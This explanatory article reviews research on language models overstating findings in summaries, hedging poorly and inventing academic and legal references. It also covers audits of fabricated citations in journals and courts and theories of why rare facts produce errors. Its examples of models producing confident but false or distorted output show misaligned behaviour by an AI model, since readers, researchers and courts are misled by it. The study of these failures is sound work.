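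Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarize them, 65 of its summaries contained one. Across the prompts, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though the difference was close to significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 broad summaries. For full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those by medical experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries, though other human writers, such as university press officers, might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts did.

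The test counts it as an error when a summary changes a finding from past to present tense. If coffee "did not" significantly increase extra heartbeats in a trial, a summary can't say that it "does not significantly increase" them, though many editors would allow the change. Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They used the original text as the standard, which is reasonable when the user has asked only for a summary of that text.

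Peters and Chin-Yee's results on remedies conflict with those of Belem and colleagues. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty may have worked better because it specifies what to keep, but nobody has compared the two instructions directly. The results also conflict on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found 9 to 20 per cent more distortion at zero than at their usual setting of 1. The second result makes sense if a model's most likely wording is the confident one, since a model at zero temperature always picks the most likely wording. The tasks and the models differed, so a user can't rely on either fix.

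### Confident wording and internal confidence

When a chatbot answers from what it learned in training, its wording can be compared with its own confidence instead of with a source. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and score how uncertain it was. They then adjusted the uncertainty scores to fit how often the verdicts were right. A version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings scored how assertive each explanation sounded.

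The correlation between the confidence and assertiveness scores was only 0.3. Confidence varied widely, while assertiveness stayed mostly in the middle of the scale, so GPT-4 explained its low-confidence verdicts in much the same tone as its high-confidence ones.

In a survey, 467 Americans rated explanations for assertiveness, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the program's. Among the survey explanations, the correlation between confidence and the program's assertiveness score fell to 0.054. That figure overstates the problem because the team had GPT-4o write a bolder and a more timid version of every explanation, which changed the wording but not the confidence and so weakened any link between them. Among the unaltered explanations the correlation was 0.14, which is still weak. These correlations show only that a reader learns little about the model's confidence from its tone. As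 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation can't show whether a model sounds too sure on average.

Chatbots may sound too certain partly because they struggle to choose words that express doubt. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models could produce expressions that match the strength of the evidence. The models' performance was limited and unstable. Improving a model's internal estimate of confidence would therefore not be enough if the model can't turn that estimate into the right word, such as "might" or "must".

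### What readers take from the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from the prose alone. The 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

When one right answer and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' internal probabilities ranked the right one higher about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked it higher about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the useful information in the probabilities about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, people also trusted the answers more than their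 accuracy justified. This may be partly because the questions chosen included so many hard ones that the models were right only about half the time.

People trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Yet people who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54 per cent, against 57 for the bare answers).

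People's confidence fell when the chatbot said "I am not sure" and rose when it said "I am sure." To simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should, Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, people's trust came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside the experiment, a warning is more useful because the reader can look the matter up.

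### A hedge that follows the evidence

A chatbot that hedges every answer is useless because readers can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 50 have a 90 per cent chance of being right and 50 have a 60 per cent chance. About 25 will be wrong. If every answer contains "may", a reader with time to check half of them has to pick at random and will find about 12 or 13 of the errors. If only the 60 per cent answers contain a hedge, the reader can check those and will find about 20.

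More hedging isn't necessarily an improvement. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates genuine markers of doubt from "performed" ones, and finds the performed kind about twice as dense in model-written texts as in texts by human experts or non-experts. A model can leave out the doubt when it reports someone else's finding and still add hesitant phrases to its own prose.

A useful hedge changes when the evidence changes, and it tells the reader what the doubt is about. For the question about breakfast and headaches, with invented evidence, that might look like this:

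| Evidence | Wording that fits it |
|---|---|
| One diary study of 80 office workers | "One small study linked skipped breakfasts to headaches, but poor sleep could explain both." |
| Several large trials that agree | "Skipping breakfast causes headaches in some people." |
| Large trials that disagree | "Two trials found more headaches and three found no difference." |
| A search that turned up nothing | "I found no study of this." |

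None of these sentences needs the word "may", and the second is stated as flatly as the one that was wrong for the diary study. They are no longer than vague versions would be, and the reader can check something in three of them.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, would not always show readers what is in doubt. It works for trivia, where the only doubt is whether the answer is right. With research findings, a model can be almost certain that a paper exists and reports weak evidence that breakfast prevents headaches. The reply should then state what the paper found confidently but express doubt about whether breakfast prevents headaches. A single level of confidence for the whole answer can't convey this difference.

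## How a model composes a reference that does not exist

Rewording can make a real study sound firmer than it is, but the 2009 study in the Ellery reply never existed. Suppose the reader asks for the full reference, and the chatbot gives a title, two authors, a journal, a year and a DOI, the identifier that a publisher assigns to an article so that people can find it online.

### One field at a time

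The model writes the reference token by token, and each field has to fit the text before it. The conversation has covered a Portuguese poet, several English versions and a line-by-line comparison, so likely words for the title include "fidelity", "metre" and "translation". The model fills the author field with surnames that tend to appear near such titles, perhaps one Portuguese and one English. Few journals print comparisons of translations, so the journal it names is quite likely to be real. The year should fall after Ellery's book came out, and 2009 fits. The DOI starts with digits that identify the publisher, which the model may have seen many times beside the journal's name. The remaining digits identify a single article, and if that article doesn't exist, any digits in the right format will look plausible.

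Each field suits the topic and the fields before it, but nothing in this procedure requires all five to belong to one work. Plausible combinations also far outnumber real articles. If 20 titles, 20 pairs of authors, 10 journals and 15 years all suit the topic, they make 60,000 combinations. Even if scholars had written 60 articles on it, only one combination in a thousand would match a real one. A model does better than choosing at random, but only to the extent that it has learned which parts go together.

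Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyzes a reference that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, gave when asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The reference was perfectly formatted and several of its parts were real, but the paper did not exist.

| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | What lies behind it |
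|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | Chitturi and Raghunathan wrote a real marketing paper together in 2007, though their initials are wrong here |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | The first four words open the title of a 2005 paper by three other people |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
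| Year, volume, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | Nothing that Niimi could trace |

A reader who looked up the journal or the first author would find both, and might well stop there.

### Five good fields, one bad reference

Suppose a model gets each of a reference's five fields right 90 per cent of the time, and errors in different fields are independent. The chance that all five are right is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59 per cent, so about four references in a list of ten would contain a mistake.

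The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot. If each field is correct 90 per cent of the time, the share of fully correct references could be as low as 50 per cent, if no two errors fell in the same reference, or as high as 90 per cent, if the errors always fell together. Real errors tend to fall together, because a model that has learned a record has usually learned several of its fields, and a model that has written a false title then chooses authors who suit it.

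We can check this against *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which had nine open models (ones anyone can download and inspect) write 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics, then checked each field against a bibliographic database and the web. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best of the nine, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the authors right in 13.1 per cent, the title in 40.2, the year in 40.6, the journal or conference in 38.6 and the DOI in 53.5. Multiplying these rates together predicts that 0.4 per cent of references would be entirely correct, but 8.0 per cent were, nearly 20 times as many. So the 59 per cent in the worked example is probably too low for a model that gets each field right 90 per cent of the time, though it shows roughly how quickly small errors add up.

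The DOI came out right more often than the title, which is odd because the DOI is the hardest field to guess. The checking procedure may be partly responsible. It looked up the DOI first when there was one, so it may have counted a genuine DOI from another paper as correct. In the other eight models, DOI accuracy was between 6 and 30 per cent.

In all nine models, author names were the least reliable field in these 15-reference lists. Citation style, such as APA or Chicago, made no measurable difference, but the first two references were noticeably more accurate than the rest. Chen and colleagues think the models list their best-remembered papers first. If so, a request for 15 references would produce a larger share of invented ones than a request for two.

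Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web access, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct in every field, 68 matched a real paper but contained an error, and 17 matched no paper. The model got titles and first authors right more often than co-authors and journals. People often mention a paper by its title and first author but rarely name the co-authors outside a reference list, so those names appear less often in the training text. A single wrong co-author also makes the whole author field incorrect.

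Niimi also found that references to frequently cited papers had more correct fields, but the year did not follow this pattern. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year from the period when the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which was for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four faulty references that Niimi prints beside the real ones, the model wrote 2023, but the real papers dated from 2020 to 2022. Four examples are too few to settle the matter, but the prompt's wording may be part of the reason.

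### When two real papers run together

Some false references concern papers that must have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a reference with the right authors and the 2020 journal, but with the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first half of that title comes from the 2014 paper, and the second half sounds like other people's surveys of the subject.

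Niimi calls this *memory interference* and compares it to a Hopfield network, an early mathematical model of memory. Each stored pattern is like a hollow in a landscape, and a cue is like a ball that rolls into the nearest one. Two hollows that are close together can merge, and the ball then stops at a point that matches neither pattern. Other researchers have shown that *attention*, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text, can take the same mathematical form as a Hopfield network.

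As Niimi says, this is an analogy, not proof of a mechanism. The study examined only GPT-4.1's answers, which don't distinguish interference from ordinary field-by-field composition, because choosing a likely title and then a likely journal would give the same result. A better test would compare papers that have near-namesakes with equally well-known papers that don't. If interference is a separate cause, the model should get references to papers with near-namesakes wrong more often. The Goodfellow example still shows that a model can garble a reference even when there is plenty of text about the paper.

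### Looking for the fault inside the model

Chen and colleagues then fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B and trained simple classifiers to detect wrong fields, such as the author or title, from the model's internal numbers. Given one right and one wrong example of the field it was trained on, a classifier picked out the wrong one 81 to 92 per cent of the time. On other fields, it did so 46 to 59 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. In this model, then, the signs of a wrong author are different from the signs of a wrong title. There was more overlap between fields when the test was repeated on a Mistral model.

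Chen and colleagues then searched for the *neurons* responsible. A neuron is one of the small units whose outputs the model adds together at each layer, and this model has about 1.77 million. They kept the neurons whose activity repeatedly predicted an error in a given field, which left between 30 for the DOI and 224 for the title. To test whether these neurons cause errors or merely accompany them, they changed the neurons' activity while the model wrote new references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in each field.

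| Field | No change | Its neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Its neurons amplified four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Journal or conference | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Silencing the chosen neurons improved titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and made years and journals slightly worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain in titles is six or seven references. Silencing the chosen neurons worked better than silencing random ones in four fields and tied in the fifth. Winning all four of the untied comparisons by chance would happen one time in 16, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

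When Chen and colleagues amplified the neurons for each field of a reference, accuracy in that field fell, and they treat this as their clearest evidence of a causal link. But they didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, and quadrupling the activity of 224 units might disrupt a model wherever those units are. Amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4 per cent, which looks more like general damage than a fault in titles. The neurons are also not very specific to their fields. Silencing the title neurons raised accuracy on years to 54.5 per cent, while silencing the year neurons lowered accuracy on years.

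The experiment supports the modest claim that some of these neurons affect how accurately one model writes references in computer science. It doesn't show that false references originate in these neurons, although the paper's title suggests they do. Silencing the author neurons also fell far short of fixing the problem, since the model still got more than three-quarters of its author lists wrong.

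### How often models do it

The share of references that don't exist varies widely between models. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and obtained about 332,000 usable ones. The share that matched no real work ranged from 14.23 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 94.93 per cent for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent. It was 50.92 per cent for GPT-5 and 21.84 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. These rates combine runs with and without online search, and they are weak evidence about the newest models because all 13 date from 2025 or earlier.

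The rates also depend on what counts as a match. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, and accepted a reference if its title was at least 90 per cent the same, letter by letter, as that of a real work. A reference with the correct title but the wrong authors and year would therefore pass, as might most of the references that Niimi classed as partly wrong. The Goodfellow hybrid would fail because half of its title is made up, although Niimi counted it as a faulty version of a real paper. The threshold seems sound, because when the team checked 400 of the rejected references by hand, 392 were wrong.

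Two results fit the account of how models compose references. Real references recurred across runs far more than false ones did, as expected if a model has one version of a remembered paper but many ways to combine the parts of an imaginary one. When Xu and colleagues asked xAI's Grok 4 Fast for papers on artificial intelligence, every reference was false, and most combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

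These rates were not intended to describe everyday use, where people usually ask for support for a particular point and may discard references they can't find.

### False references in published papers

Some invented references reach the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimated that these four collections would gain 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

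The figure of 146,932 false references is an estimate. Some references have always failed to match any database because of typing errors, obscure journals or faults in the matching software, so Zhao and colleagues measured how common this was before chatbots came into wide use and treated only the later excess as hallucinated. If 100 of every 10,000 references used to have no match and 127 have none now, the excess is 27, or 0.27 per cent, but the method doesn't show which 27 of the 127 are false. They found an excess of 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central in August 2025. In SSRN, which holds working papers in law and the social sciences, it was 1.91 per cent.

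The data stopped in August, so the annual figure assumes that the trend continued until December. About two-thirds of August's estimated total came from PubMed Central, where the audit checked one paper in ten. The method would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for reasons other than chatbots. But there is reasonable evidence that chatbots are the main cause, since the excess is larger in fields and papers whose prose has more signs of AI writing. The total may even be too low, because the audit accepted a reference as genuine if several papers had cited the same title, even if they had all copied a false reference.

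To learn which scholars the false references name, Zhao and colleagues used the date of each unmatched reference in the arXiv papers to estimate the probability that it was hallucinated. The names in hallucinated references were 22.2 per cent less likely to match any real author, so the models were making up people as well as titles. When a name belonged to a real person, that person tended to be prominent, with 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than scholars named in genuine references from the same field and month. The hallucinated references also named men slightly more often, by 6.4 percentage points, a result Zhao and colleagues call suggestive.

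Composing a reference field by field should produce the bias towards prominent scholars. The names of people who publish a lot appear most often beside the vocabulary of their subject, so the model is likely to choose them when it needs an author. The genuine references in the same papers were also biased towards prominent authors, perhaps because a chatbot suggested some of those too.

Peer review removes few of the false references. Zhao and colleagues tracked bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

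In a separate audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues confirmed false references individually instead of estimating an excess. About one biomedical paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

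CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program checked 97.1 million references. The program looked up each reference's PubMed identifier, the number a large medical index gives a paper, and compared the paper it found with the one the reference described. If they differed, it searched four databases for the claimed title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. It found 4,046 fabricated references. One 2025 paper, on a surgical technique for rerouting urine, had 30 references that the program could check, and 60 per cent of them were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as their authors.

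Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers from the archive's open-access section. Topaz's Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, so it could catch an invented study only if the reference also carried the number of a real paper. This probably accounts for much of the difference. The team estimated that 91 per cent of the references they flagged were fabricated, but they did not estimate how many they had missed, so their count is best read as a minimum. Both audits found that the sharp rise started around the middle of 2024.

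Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also produce fabricated references, as do individual researchers who cheat. A mill can use a chatbot too. Topaz's team could not determine the cause in any given case, but they did find patterns typical of a mill. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them.

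Some false references are older than ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security and found a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" in a paper from 2022. The reference named a 2021 conference, but they found no such paper in its proceedings. Human error was already producing invalid references, but they have clearly become more common. In the sample, the proportion of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61 per cent in 2025.

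### Invented cases in court

A legal citation is as easy to compose as an academic one. It has the names of two parties, a volume, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year, always in the same order. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks these errors, told the news agency AFP that this fixed format makes it easy for an AI to follow the template and generate fakes (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to be sure a case exists is to look it up.

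In one Louisiana case, a lawyer used Claude to draft a document, and a clerk noticed invented quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. Chatbots are poor at detecting fabrications. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models whether academic references were real, the average score was 38 per cent, worse than guessing.

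Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Vaquill, which sells legal software, reports that the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a court handled without a written decision, and it depends partly on people submitting cases. It also includes errors other than invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were citations of cases that don't exist, 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations.

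In April 2026, Charlotin said in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that the rate was increasing and that the total had passed 1,200. Growth appears to have levelled off since then. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year. The database's totals also point to a plateau, since they imply about five new entries a day between April and October. The plateau is high, though, with Legal Reader counting 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. The figures for recent months may also rise as people report decisions that the database has missed.

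## Why errors concentrate in niche subjects

Chatbots seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears on many web pages, while the history of a little-read Portuguese poet's English translations may appear on only three. Researchers call rarely mentioned subjects the *long tail*. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes obscure people and places, specialist expertise, languages with little text online, and historical facts with few digital traces. According to the survey, models often answer questions about these subjects with fluent false statements instead of expressing doubt.

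Pretraining may be part of the explanation. In a paper OpenAI published in 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that pretraining would cause a model to make certain errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

### Recognising a true statement and writing one

Their argument starts with a yes-or-no test. Someone shows the model a plausible statement and asks whether it is valid. Half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It answers yes if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that does badly on the test must also write false statements, because

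err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the base model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the yes-or-no test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

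The proof considers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If it classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it classifies a valid statement as an error, it gives that statement too little probability. When δ is small, the statements below the threshold still have about the right total probability. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so errors receive the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

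If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no evidence for any particular date and gives each one a probability of 1/365. Of the 365 possible statements, one is valid and 364 are errors. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model classifies every date as an error. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the valid date, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. This is very close to the actual error rate of a model that picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

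Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, which is what training optimizes for.

### Facts that appear once

To apply this to a whole subject, we need to know how much of it is missing from the training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from the number of facts that appear exactly once.

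Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the person's birthday is no longer in the data. A new mention therefore has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the data. A base model can only guess at such birthdays, and it will nearly always guess wrong. So if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in training, the base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong.

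The 20 per cent figure is a share of all mentions, so a famous person's birthday counts many times. The predicted errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, and a model may correctly recall a birthday it saw only once. The exact theorem also subtracts a correction for sample size. For birthdays and a well-calibrated model, the 20 per cent falls to about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples and about 8 per cent with one million.

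Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theory allows false statements to rise more slowly than facts seen once, because the models also became less well calibrated, and miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate.

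They then used this loophole deliberately by fine-tuning small language models on made-up biographies and repeating a few of them many times, which made the models overconfident about those people. In one model, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times cut false statements by about 40 per cent when the choice of person was left open, because the model kept to people it had learned well. But its answers to questions about particular people became hardly any more accurate. A chatbot can't choose a more familiar person when a reader asks specifically about the Portuguese poet.

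Miao and Kearns used small, old models, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed their paper for the journal. The paper is still decent evidence that rare facts cause errors, because Miao and Kearns set the share of rare facts themselves instead of only observing it.

### Where the argument stops

The bound applies to base models, and OpenAI's researchers say hallucination is inevitable only for them. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors. It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. Post-training could move a chatbot toward this behavior, though the same researchers argue that the usual grading rewards guessing.

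The theorem about facts seen once also assumes that the facts are arbitrary. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, illustrate this with the year *The Shining* came out, which can't be worked out from a rule. A model can correctly say that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison, because it follows from a rule. The original 2023 theory treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. But specialist fields often have more structure than that. For example, a chemist can make a sensible guess about a compound that nobody has described.

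Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once in the training data made more correct discoveries. The probability that a model gives to unseen statements therefore leads to discoveries as well as errors. If half of the plausible candidates are true, the model should make about one discovery for each false statement. Guessing may be useful in niche subjects with strong rules, but not for details such as a journal article's volume number, which no rule helps predict.

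The theorem also assumes that each question has a single correct answer, apart from "I don't know", and a contested question about which translation is most faithful may not have one. If it doesn't, nobody can classify the chatbot's verdict on Ellery as valid or as an error, so the formula gives no number. The argument can help explain the invented 2009 study, but not the verdict.

### Rare subjects in practice

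Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, looked for the effect within a single field, mental health. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, to write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered three disorders that differ in how much people have written about them, with one general review and one specialised review of digital treatments for each disorder. Researchers had run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance.

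GPT-4o supplied 176 references, of which 35, or 19.9 per cent, were fabricated.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Fabricated, both | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% | 41 of 64 |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% | 26 of 43 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% | 10 of 34 |

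(The paper's abstract gives 20 of 34 for the last figure, but its table and results section both support 10.)

The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large and in the expected direction. Specialisation had a less consistent effect. The specialised review of binge eating disorder had a much higher rate of fabrication than the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate. With one reply per prompt, each comparison rests on two pieces of text, and asking again might have reversed the difference. References in the same reply may also go wrong together, so the 176 references carry less information than 176 independent trials would, and the study's significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

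A quick check would not have caught many of the fabrications. GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

In another study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi again had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer science papers, and used each paper's citation count as a rough guide to how often it appeared in the training text. Among the 81 references that matched a real paper, the similarity between GPT-4.1's version and the true record rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Above about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the record almost word for word.

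That correlation leaves out the 19 wholly invented papers, which have no citations to count. It shows that GPT-4.1 garbles obscure papers more than famous ones, but only suggests that it invents more papers on topics where the real ones are obscure. The prompt also required five papers per topic and allowed no explanation, so the model could not decline, although it could leave individual fields blank. It might have invented fewer papers if it had been able to say that it knew of only two.

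The pattern extends beyond references. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of how to stop models from copying protected text, includes a test in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies. The share of correct claims was substantially lower for rarely mentioned people than for well-known ones.

### Recognising a name without recalling the facts

Rarity doesn't explain why a chatbot answers when it could say that it doesn't know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They broke its internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

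One group of features in Claude promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". These "can't answer" features seem to be on by default whenever the model is acting as an assistant. Features for familiar names switch them off, so when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude replies "Basketball". When someone asks about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, the "can't answer" features stay on and Claude declines to answer. Without the assistant format, the same model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a base model would.

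Familiarity with a name is only a rough sign that the model knows the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors and a less familiar name, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. In the Karpathy case, some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. When they artificially switched the known-name features on for Michael Batkin, Claude gave him a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

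If this account is right, chatbots may make fewer errors about the most obscure subjects than about half-familiar ones. The "can't answer" features would stay on for a poet whom nobody mentions but might switch off for one with a modest reputation, even though the model has almost no information about the translations.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into those the model could give at least two correct facts about and those it got everything wrong about. Across all four categories, one feature was active for known names, such as "Yellow Submarine", and another for unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

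Artificially increasing the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline almost every question and weakened the connection the model normally uses to look up facts about a name. Increasing the "known" feature led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist, but it only slightly reduced refusals across 100 questions about unfamiliar names. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in a Llama model. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also changed how the chat model behaved, so post-training probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

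Both teams had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to change the answers. Lindsey and colleagues also found that switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and they describe the circuit as only part of the explanation. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Karpathy case shows one way a chatbot can invent an answer, but nobody knows how many inventions happen that way.

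### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Larger models store more obscure facts, and their coverage of some niche subjects has improved quickly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking successive models about a hacking contest that a student group runs at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges, much as Claude did with Karpathy's paper. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

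Li then tested this more systematically with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, added roughly the same number of points to the score. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, although they did reason better. Li's explanation is that reasoning is a method, which a better design can fit into less space, while a fact like an institution's founding year can't be derived from anything else and has to take up space. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one real thing connected with that person's work.

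Li, the sole author, works for Pine AI. The choice of questions somewhat favours the conclusion, because the filtering removed any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The score also treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so it measures how many questions models answer correctly but not how often they invent answers.

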